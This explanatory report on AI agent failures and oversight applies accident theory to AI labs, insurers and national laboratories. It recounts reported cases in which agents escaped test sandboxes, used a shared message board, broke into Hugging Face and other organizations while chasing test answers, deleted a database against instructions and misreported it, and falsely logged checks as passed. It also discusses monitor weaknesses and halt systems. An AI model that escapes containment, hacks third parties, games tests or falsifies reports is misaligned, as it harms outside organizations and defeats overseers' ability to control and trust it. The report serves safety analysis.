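Similar behavior can also be useful. In simulated markets, prices stayed closer to true values as AI agents replaced random traders. But when every agent read commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling them to trade on the lower value, the pricing error in all-AI markets rose to five to seven times the baseline. Some of the damage therefore came from following bad instructions. Each market also used copies of a single model, so the results don't show how much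 a mix of models would have helped.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses invented numbers to argue that backups and monitoring reduce only the local part of the risk, and that reducing the shared part requires a structural change. One such change is to install updates in stages. If ten of the 100 sites try an update first, and a flaw appears before the rest install it, the expected harm from the shared flaw falls from 100 to 1.

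This works only if the flaw appears quickly, which again favors the large service. A developer that applies an update to 1 percent of its billion daily uses will see a one-in-a-million fault about ten times on the first day. Ten laboratories working at the pace of the Ginkgo project would need more than a year to see it once.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Independent failures can still combine into a disaster. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of why this happens after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Perrow (2001) explains in *Accidents, Normal* that the danger depends on two properties of a system. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot easily see, which lets small failures combine. Coupling is tight when steps follow each other without delay, in a fixed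 order and with little slack, which lets failures spread before anyone understands them.

At Three Mile Island, four small failures occurred together, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Their instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and they made matters worse by doing what they had been trained to do. More than half of the radioactive core melted. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are an unavoidable feature of the system, even if they are rare.

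A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can replace an absent teacher. In his chart, Perrow groups research firms and the Department of Energy with universities, but he places nuclear plants, chemical plants and work with DNA among the systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The table applies his criteria to systems he did not classify.

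| System | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| A materials laboratory like the A-Lab | Fairly complex, because each result affects the next experiment | Loose, because a jammed robot can wait until morning |
| A national laboratory platform | Complex, because one laboratory's error can enter a model that others use | Loose if people approve each update, tighter if updates install themselves |
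| AI agents that answer letters for many firms | Complex where the agents deal with each other | Mostly loose, because clerks can correct many mistakes later |
| AI agents that trade with each other | Very complex, because each reacts to the others | Very tight, because prices can collapse within minutes |

A laboratory that grows dangerous microbes would be more tightly coupled than the A-Lab, because an infection can spread overnight, before staff return. Wide deployment and centralized programs therefore both include some systems that Perrow would worry about and some he would not.

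Perrow's theory implies that complex, tightly coupled systems are hard to manage. Tight coupling calls for central decisions, because only the people at the top can see the whole system, but complexity calls for local ones, because only the operators can make sense of a small, strange failure. Perrow saw no clear way to have both. A platform's managers might be able to withdraw a bad model from every laboratory at once, but a technician who notices that a powder is the wrong color may be the first to know of a problem.

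Perrow became somewhat more optimistic after the year 2000, when date errors affected many computers but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. This is encouraging for wide deployment, but a faulty model update comes without warning, whereas engineers had spent years fixing the date problem and everyone knew when to expect trouble.

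### The reply from aircraft carriers

Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic, because some organizations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organizations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes US Navy aircraft carriers, where young and often inexperienced crews land jets on a short, moving deck.

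Each plane landing on an aircraft carrier catches a cable, and the crew must set four braking engines for the plane's weight and speed. A wrong setting can tear off the plane's hook or let it roll into the sea. Separate teams in different compartments set the engines by hand, so all four are unlikely to be wrong unless the tower sends the wrong instruction. Up to a dozen people listen in on the settings. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck can suspend flight operations, and is not punished for a false alarm.

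Rochlin and colleagues estimated that about one setting in a million was seriously wrong and went uncorrected. The estimate is rough because it relies on experienced crew members, who recalled six or seven such errors across the fleet in 20 years. The carrier *Enterprise* had made about a million settings without losing an aircraft this way, but by the rule of three the true rate could have been as high as three in a million.

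*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes both theories. The carriers had stable technology that their crews understood well, and in peacetime they could cancel flights in bad weather. AI developers replace their models frequently and do not fully understand them, so a laboratory that copied the Navy's habits might not get the same results. Letting a sailor stop a landing also works because waiting is usually safe. Pausing an agent that schedules urgent patients may not be safe, even if pausing a furnace is.

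Leveson and colleagues criticize Perrow for classifying whole industries, when engineers can choose how complex and tightly coupled a particular system is. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept planes far apart. Leveson and colleagues also distinguish reliability from safety. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although each part worked as specified, because its software registered vibration in the landing legs as contact with the ground and shut off the engines. A backup copy of the software would not have helped, because it would have made the same error.

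Their approach seems the most useful for AI because it gives engineers something to change. A laboratory platform can hold new results for a day before adding them to a shared model, and an exchange can make trading agents pause. Both changes cause delays, which a laboratory with slow furnaces can tolerate more easily than a trading firm can.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Both worked examples assume that failures are random and occur at a constant rate. A model that behaves differently when observed violates this assumption. If it follows the rules whenever it recognizes a test, 36 million clean tests are no more informative than 36. Jones and colleagues' forecasts are similarly limited because they assume that test queries resemble the ones people will send later. Failures are also not random when a user is malicious, because someone who finds the one prompt in a million that triggers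 a fault can send it repeatedly.

Failure rates can also change with each update. If a laboratory replaces its model halfway through 36,000 experiments without a failure, only the last 18,000 apply to the new model, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of one failure in 6,000 instead of one in 12,000. A busy public service can collect that much new evidence in a couple of seconds. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* finds that routine variation in daily work can also gradually make safeguards less independent. For example, two people who check an agent's code separately might start to rely on each other when they are busy.

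The arithmetic is least helpful for a single irreversible event. *Organizing for Reliability* describes the early interest in groups for which "the first error was the last trial". Such a group cannot learn its failure rate from experience. If one escaped pathogen could cause as much harm as a hundred, the chance of at least one failure matters far more than the number of sites that fail together. In the example, that chance is 63 percent a year for independent sites and 1 percent for sites that fail together.

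That comparison does not justify giving every laboratory the same model, because a shared model adds a common flaw, and each site can still have its own broken valves and careless mistakes. Reducing the number of sites is more effective. With two laboratories instead of 100, each with the same 1 percent annual risk, the chance of at least one failure is at most 2 percent a year.

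## Where AI systems have already slipped out of control

Until 2026, most writing about loss of control relied on thought experiments and staged tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organizations' computers. These cases, the best documented so far, all happened while developers were training or testing models. Reports from commercial use are more scattered, and no case from a national laboratory seems to be public, partly because the developers searched their records and almost nobody else did.

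### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was giving several models a very hard hacking test in environments that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Most of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model.

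The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent left a note in a software service that many separate runs shared, asking whether other agents had a file it was missing. Others began leaving notes too, and the service became an unofficial message board. On 26 May an agent found a way to reach the internet through the same service, and the agents later shared such methods on the board. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service, and the people who handled the crash did not know about the board. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet with a new board.

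The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and passwords. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the public models or datasets. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, after about two and a half days, and later counted about 17,600 actions in the whole campaign. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network. An alert there on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the test runs that day.

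The alert came eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face. One OpenAI team had seen unauthorized internet access in late May, but the company took about seven weeks to begin the investigation that uncovered what the agents were doing. The loss of control was temporary because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew. OpenAI first failed to constrain the agents, then mishandled the early warnings.

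The agents were only trying to score well on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the intrusion. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read that the test also checked how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attacks could not have raised the agents' scores.

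The agents also influenced each other. One hesitated because the work seemed unauthorized, then proceeded after another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Faulty procedures and misalignment were both necessary for the intrusion, and fixing either one might have prevented it. Critics object to calling any of this "rogue AI". A *Wall Street Journal* commentary, quoted in Center for Genetics and Society's *Is AI the End of the World as We Know It?*, argues that people built the test, removed the restraints and left a route open, and that the phrase hides those decisions. Much of this is right. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses for customers. It also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not turned it on for these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current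 version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But nobody told the agents to set up a message board or attack another company.

### The September escape and the pause

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold and that the company had announced new protocols for keeping control of models during training. About a month later, another agent escaped.

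On 20 September an unreleased model was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone ended the run manually about two and a half hours later.

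The known harm was slight, but the delay in stopping the agent is worrying. In July, detection took days. This time it took minutes, but a person who knew about the escape still did not end it for about two and a half hours. An agent that can break into a company in a few days could do a lot in that time.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that this was the first such escape OpenAI had admitted since its August reforms, and takes it as a sign that the reforms were insufficient. The company stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found several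 previously unknown flaws, including one in a compression program that much of the web depends on. Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI has since built faster ways to halt a run.

Fast alerts depend on the monitor covering what the agent does. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI, examined OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. BNN Bloomberg reports that they found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards it relies on, but they had not verified the fixes.

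### What the developers found when they searched

The July intrusion led both companies to review their old records. OpenAI's review had wider consequences, and by late October the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. One agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site in June, and the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records.

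Outsiders found some of the cases first. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. After independent researchers published a report on the episode, OpenAI acknowledged it and admitted that it had not disclosed it. This partly supports the argument that closed research can hide failures, although the evidence in this case was on a public website.

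The research firm Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. Six of those runs, across three incidents, led to break-ins at real organizations. In each incident, the model was supposed to attack a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup gave it access. The worst incident exposed several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published harmful code on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, a model searched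 about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognized that it was in a real company's systems and carried on. Mythos 5 considered early on that its target might be real, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The newest, a research model, stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases.

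In July the developer thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributed them to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later diagnosis seems more convincing, because a correct network setting would have kept Opus 4.7 away from the company but would not have made it more willing to stop.

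The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth break-in, from January, which turned up only in August while staff were gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

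| Incident | Harm | Time until the developer noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Private data and passwords taken; code run on dozens of servers | 8 days after the break-in | Hugging Face cut access after about 2.5 days; OpenAI stopped the runs from 19 July |
| OpenAI research model, 20 September 2026 | Unauthorized questions to a public chatbot | 15 minutes | A person stopped it about 2.5 hours after the alert |
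| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April 2026 | Break-ins at three organizations | About three months for the earliest | No one intervened during the runs; Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on 23 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January 2026 | Unauthorized access to an outside system | About seven months | No one intervened during the run |

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one contractor, Irregular. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reports that a Meta model broke into a real company during a test that Irregular was helping to run, again because the model had internet access by mistake. These five incidents are an ordinary common-cause failure, so counting them as independent would exaggerate how often models escape, though five would be a fair count of the organizations harmed.

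### Commercial use

Companies that rent AI agents rarely publish a dated timeline of what went wrong, so the main collections of commercial incidents draw on the news. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether the report describes a new incident or an old one. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to pick out possible AI incidents from news articles. Both collections are useful for finding examples, but neither can provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many uses of AI went well. Both will also miss failures that go unreported, such as an insurer's agent miscalculating a few hundred claims.

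The evidence is more systematic for agents that AI developers use internally. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) summarizes a pilot study in which METR analyzed 44 documented cases of misalignment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR judged that agents in February and March could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning copies running without permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. There is no equivalent study of agents used by the companies' customers.

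A well-known commercial case shows why the time needed to halt an AI system can be the wrong thing to measure. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit, and had told the agent to stop making changes. It deleted his live database anyway, then wrongly told him that he could not restore it. Lemkin noticed while he was still working with the agent, but the deletion was already finished, so an off switch could not have brought the data back. He recovered it from a saved copy.

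#### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed by *The Jerusalem Post*, thought that hijacking the tool was the only new element and that the thieves could have done the rest without AI.

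The Binance case is misuse because thieves took control of the company's tool, whereas nobody wanted the agents at Hugging Face to do what they did. The distinction matters when a company chooses a remedy. Better alignment training might have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking a third party. It would have helped Binance only if the tool could distinguish a thief's instructions from an employee's. Limiting what the tool could access would probably have been more reliable, and it would also have reduced the damage if the tool had been misaligned.

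A collection that listed both cases only as "AI agent compromises company" would be accurate but not very useful. The Binance case, with losses of $6.3 billion, would also dominate any total of money lost to AI incidents, although it is almost no evidence of how often AI systems do things that nobody wants.

#### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

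Clusters like this can happen by chance and still look like a pattern. Suppose well-known organizations together average one large outage a week, and the outages are independent. Five or more would then fall in the same week about 0.4 percent of the time, or roughly once every five years.

AI did contribute indirectly to at least one of the outages. Organizations have been hurrying to repair software flaws that AI has found, and a rushed repair can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on such repairs. In that case, people made a mistake while fixing flaws AI had found, and no AI system escaped control. A collection of incidents based on the first week's headlines could easily have recorded five AI failures.

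### Government science

The closest public case in a government setting comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. In August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a hacking test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the model created online profiles and used them to pressure a software developer to accept malicious code into an open-source project, but the developer refused. The institute is a government body, but it was testing a commercial model, much as AI companies do themselves, and the test had nothing to do with automating research.

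The Center for Genetics and Society describes a more alarming government failure, which CNN reported in September. A US military analyst submitted an AI-assisted intelligence report falsely claiming that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces came close to boarding the ship before someone checked the claim. The AI had only written text and could still be stopped, so the danger came from people who were ready to act on what it wrote.

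For national laboratories, the lack of public cases is weak evidence of safety. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If a laboratory had completed 5,000 agent runs with the same failure rate, it would still have an 81 percent chance of having had no failure at all. (The true rate for laboratory work is probably lower, since those models had instructions to hack something.)

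A failure might also have gone unnoticed. The first two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the break-ins, and Anthropic took months to detect them. A laboratory that has never searched its agents' records knows little about what is in them. Even if it found a failure, the public might not hear about it, because some of the work is secret and the Genesis program's annual reports don't have to cover accidents.

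There are still two reasons to expect fewer escapes in this setting. The agent at the Advanced Light Source needs an operator's approval to change anything on the machine, and nobody rewards it for breaking into a neighbor's computer. But both reasons are based on the design, and the laboratories' publications do not strengthen them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's low-risk claim

These incidents did not come close to a catastrophe, and in August Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause one. The report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped the company's tests. It also considers a misaligned model less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through the company's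 own use. On this point, Anthropic agrees with those who see internal deployment as the greater danger.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument. Their best guess was that the risk as of July was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

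If a company is safe because its models are too weak to cause serious harm, that safety is temporary, whereas good alignment may carry over to the next model. Each improvement in capability removes some of the protection, and METR's time-horizon estimates suggest that models are improving quickly.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it existed. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is consistent with the break-ins, which Anthropic's routine monitoring did not catch.

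Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal report, without the wider access that METR had for its November assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. This makes the unfavorable findings easier to trust.

### How to read the developers' count

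Developers have by far the most documented escapes, but two things inflate their count relative to other settings. They have the most capable models, often months before anyone else, and a weaker model might not have found a way out. They also watch their models most closely. One developer searched 481 million transcripts for signs that its agents had gone somewhere they shouldn't have, and no insurer has run a search on that scale.

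Testing further raises the number of incidents, because hacking tests ask a model to break into something and developers often remove safeguards to see what it can do. After the July intrusion, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT service could reduce how often a model tried to compromise the test infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

That is encouraging for customers, but the sheer number of runs can offset much of the benefit. Suppose an agent escapes once in 20,000 test runs, and ordinary safeguards make this 100 times rarer. If customers start ten million agent runs a day, there will be about five escapes a day, spread among companies that mostly aren't looking for them. The developers' count may therefore overstate the share of escapes that happen at developers. It may also understate the total, since even OpenAI learned of some of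 its own escapes from outsiders.

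## Who can see a failure and stop it

OpenAI's and Anthropic's escaped agents left traces on other organizations' computers. A fault that only falsifies records would leave much less evidence. Suppose a developer updates a commercial model, and the new version writes "check passed" for about one in every 50 safety checks without running the check. Nobody intended this, but tasks that finished sooner earned slightly better scores in training.

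A national laboratory and an insurance company both use the model. The laboratory's agent should test an exhaust fan before it heats a furnace, and the insurer's agent should confirm that a bank account belongs to the customer before it pays a claim. Nearly all the fans work and nearly all the accounts are right, so a skipped check usually does no harm. If the agents skip one check in 50 and one fan in 1,000 is broken, a furnace will run without ventilation once in 50,000 runs. At 30 runs a day, that would happen about once every four and a half years. If the developer's customers make a million payments a day and one account in 1,000 is wrong, 20 payments will go to the wrong person every day.

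The log looks perfect in both places because the model writes it. If the laboratory compared 200 log entries with a second record, such as readings from the fan's power meter, it would have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one test that never happened. An interlock that cut power to the furnace whenever the fan stopped would prevent the accident, but the model would keep writing false entries.

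### At a national laboratory

A technician who noticed the idle fan could stop work at once, because the Department of Energy's worker safety rule, 10 CFR Part 851, lets contractors' employees do so when they find a serious hazard. Nuclear facilities have stricter rules under 10 CFR Part 830. The contractor must analyze what could go wrong, get the Department's approval for the analysis, and check whether any later change to equipment or procedures falls outside it. Contractors must also report accidents and some near misses to a Department database.

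Most offices have nothing comparable. But these rules predate AI agents, and a contractor might not count an update to a commercial model as a change to the facility, particularly if the agent only tests a fan and keeps the log. The technician can stop only one furnace, while the same model may be running at several other laboratories.

It is much less clear who would stop the model everywhere. In December 2025, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* recommended that the Department establish a comprehensive framework for governing AI. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported that the Department "lacks an enterprise-wide framework" for AI and cybersecurity. On AI, the inspector general stated only what the Department should do, so MeriTalk's claim is stronger.

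The findings on cybersecurity are more definite. The Department had no central structure for overseeing risks across all its sites or for processing security data as it arrived. Officials said the lines of authority were unclear. Some sites took orders from the federal office that supervises them locally but not from the Department's chief information officer, and some resisted that officer's requirements as "unfunded mandates". If the chief information officer told all 17 national laboratories to switch off a model, a few might first dispute whether the order applied to them.

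Contractors receive more than 90 percent of the Department's funding, so most of the people who understand a given machine do not work for the government. The Department also has fewer federal employees to supervise them. It had 15,705 at the start of 2025 and lost more than 3,500 during the year.

The U.S. Department of Energy's rules for AI would probably not catch the false log. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), a board chaired by the deputy secretary governs AI across the Department but has to meet only once a year. All its members must be federal employees, and laboratory staff may advise the board but not take part in its decisions. Offices identify their own "high-impact" uses of AI with a checklist, mostly during an annual inventory or when they buy software. If the owner of a high-impact use cannot put the required safeguards in place, the chief AI officer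 decides whether to grant a waiver or end the use.

This is a sensible way to decide whether a use of AI should exist, but it is poor at detecting failures because it depends on people reporting problems they already know about. The laboratory's agent is nominally subject to a safeguard, which it passes every time.

Classification makes each step harder. A laboratory doing secret work may be unable to send the agent's records to the developer, who understands the model best. If the model runs on an isolated government computer, the developer also cannot see the failures in usage data. A scientist who finds the false entries may need permission to warn a colleague at another laboratory. However, secret programs do have inspectors with security clearances.

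Work on Genesis has since produced some useful tools. An investigator could use the program's agent cards to find out which laboratories use the faulty model, if every laboratory keeps its cards up to date. The Livermore recommendations include a kill switch for agents that control instruments. Neither appears to specify who may order all the laboratories to use the switch at once. The inspector general must publish a list of management challenges every year, and the next one, due around the end of 2026, should give some idea of whether the Department has made progress.

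### Among a developer's customers

The first person to notice would probably be one of the insurer's customers, whose money did not arrive. The insurer would pay again and might assume that somebody had mistyped an account number. Each of the developer's customers would see only a few such errors. Only the developer could see that hundreds of them began on the day of the update, and only if its customers complained or it studied its own records.

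For a use this ordinary, the insurer probably has no legal duty to tell the developer, and the developer probably has none to tell the other insurers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. A rule based on this cybersecurity proposal might stop a thief from taking over the insurer's agent, but it would not necessarily make anyone report a skipped check.

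Liability gives the insurer another reason to look for failures. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The insurer would likewise still owe its customer the money, though its contract with the developer might let it recover the loss. Liability would help much less with harm that is hard to trace, such as an illness that appears years after someone breathed furnace fumes.

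Any one company can easily stop its own agent, as when a clerk switches off the insurer's copy. The developer can withdraw the new version from its own servers for everyone, but that would also interrupt companies whose agents were doing urgent work. If the model is downloadable, the copies on other people's computers will keep running until each owner replaces them.

#### Utah's prescription pilot

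A customer can also limit the damage by giving an agent more freedom only as evidence accumulates. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

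If 100 patients are treated without a bad prescription, the rule of three puts the error rate below 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. With 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6 percent, or about one in 170. Such evidence seems a reasonable basis for loosening the rules on a skin cream that a patient can stop using, but that rate of serious errors would be far too high for a heart drug that could kill someone within a day.

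What the physician can do also changes at each step. Before the prescription goes out, the physician can prevent the harm. Afterward, the physician can only call the patient. Once the weekly samples begin, many prescriptions will never have a human reader. Suppose the service writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, an update makes 1 percent of them wrong, and the physician reads 20. The chance of seeing at least one of the ten bad prescriptions is

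$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%$$

so the physician would need five or six weeks on average to find the fault, by which time about 55 patients would have received a bad prescription. A cautious regulator would send each new version of the model back to the first step.

Even a review of every case could miss a check that the AI recorded but never made. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If the AI recorded that a patient was not pregnant without asking her, the prescription would look correct to a physician who saw only the AI's summary. To catch the error, the physician would need the patient's own answers. The insurer could copy Utah's steps by having a clerk approve the first 100 payments, but the clerk would have to contact the bank rather than rely on the agent's note that it had.

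### Inside an AI company

AI developers can watch and stop their own agents better than the insurer or the laboratory can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company does this. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company treats a model differently during research, while employees use it, and after public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

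During research, OpenAI relies on isolation as well as alignment to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and has its strongest models continually try to break through the barriers that isolate them. Once employees start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It monitors all such use of its advanced models, but relies more on alignment because it can no longer keep the model isolated. After public release, it also looks for misuse visible only across several accounts.

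The model with the false log would be most dangerous to OpenAI while employees were using it, because it might falsely report that a change to the company's own code had passed its tests. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, so they could take longer to catch a habit of cheating that never appeared in the reasoning.

#### The 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can stop any research job that uses the company's advanced models. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), software that monitors the model stops a job by sending its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the servers check its permission and refuse the request. Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. It works even if the researcher who wrote the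 job did not include an off switch. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request until it is working again.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set an expectation that staff pause an activity if nobody clears an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert took 15 minutes to appear and staff then used the full half hour, the agent would run for almost 46 minutes, and the halt would account for about 1 percent of that time. A deadline also helps only if people meet it, and in September, stopping the escaped model took two and a half hours from the alert.

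Refusing a model's requests stops it from producing more output but does not undo what it has already done. If the agent had started an ordinary program on another server, that program could keep running without the model. Code with a false test report would stay in use until someone removed it. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for withdrawing its public services.

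Everyone who can order these halts answers to OpenAI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company introduced an internal reporting process in September, which makes it somewhat easier for incidents to become public. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the internal safety group decides if people disagree. This is better than leaving disclosure to the team that made the mistake, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

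#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. OpenAI therefore requires reviews now, while its safety cases are incomplete.

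A good safety case would address the false log by including other evidence that the checks took place. The company could provide data from a separate sensor, or results from tests in which staff broke something on purpose to see whether the agent reported it. Log entries reading "check passed" would not be enough, however many there were, because the faulty model writes those too.

### What tests of a model miss

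Testing the model more thoroughly would reveal some of these problems, but others come from how people and software work together. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that even a correct command can come too late, because people act more slowly than AI.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applied this kind of analysis to an imaginary AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. The researchers reconstructed the company's safeguards from public documents and used three methods from other dangerous industries. They used the first to check who was responsible for each action under the published safety policies, the second to list the ways each command could go wrong, and the third to examine how ordinary variation in daily work could combine into a failure even though nothing had broken.

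The published policies were fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls, but often did not identify the person in charge. They named someone who could expand an agent's use before a full review, but no one with the authority to restrict or pause an agent, or to report an incident. The researchers acknowledge that such people may exist inside the companies, and the study appeared in June, before OpenAI published its account of Control Room.

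The analysis of commands found that an order to stop an agent can fail because the warning waits in a queue or the company's procedure takes too long. Developers say their monitors review an agent's work after the session ends. If an agent acts every ten seconds and a warning arrives 30 minutes late, the agent will have taken 180 more actions, and a reviewer may already have approved its code.

The study of daily work found four ways in which safeguards can decay:

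- **Controls weaken together.** A busy company grants exceptions, removes alarms that have never found anything and gives each reviewer more to read. Suppose four independent checks each catch 90 percent of bad changes, so that one in 10,000 gets past all of them. If each check slips to 70 percent, 81 in 10,000 will get through.
- **A new model arrives overnight.** The monitors and limits still suit the old one.
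- **The agent's work becomes the standard.** As it writes more of the tests and documentation, its own mistakes begin to look normal.
- **The explanation influences the reviewer.** A person who first reads the agent's account of a change tends to confirm that account instead of examining the code independently.

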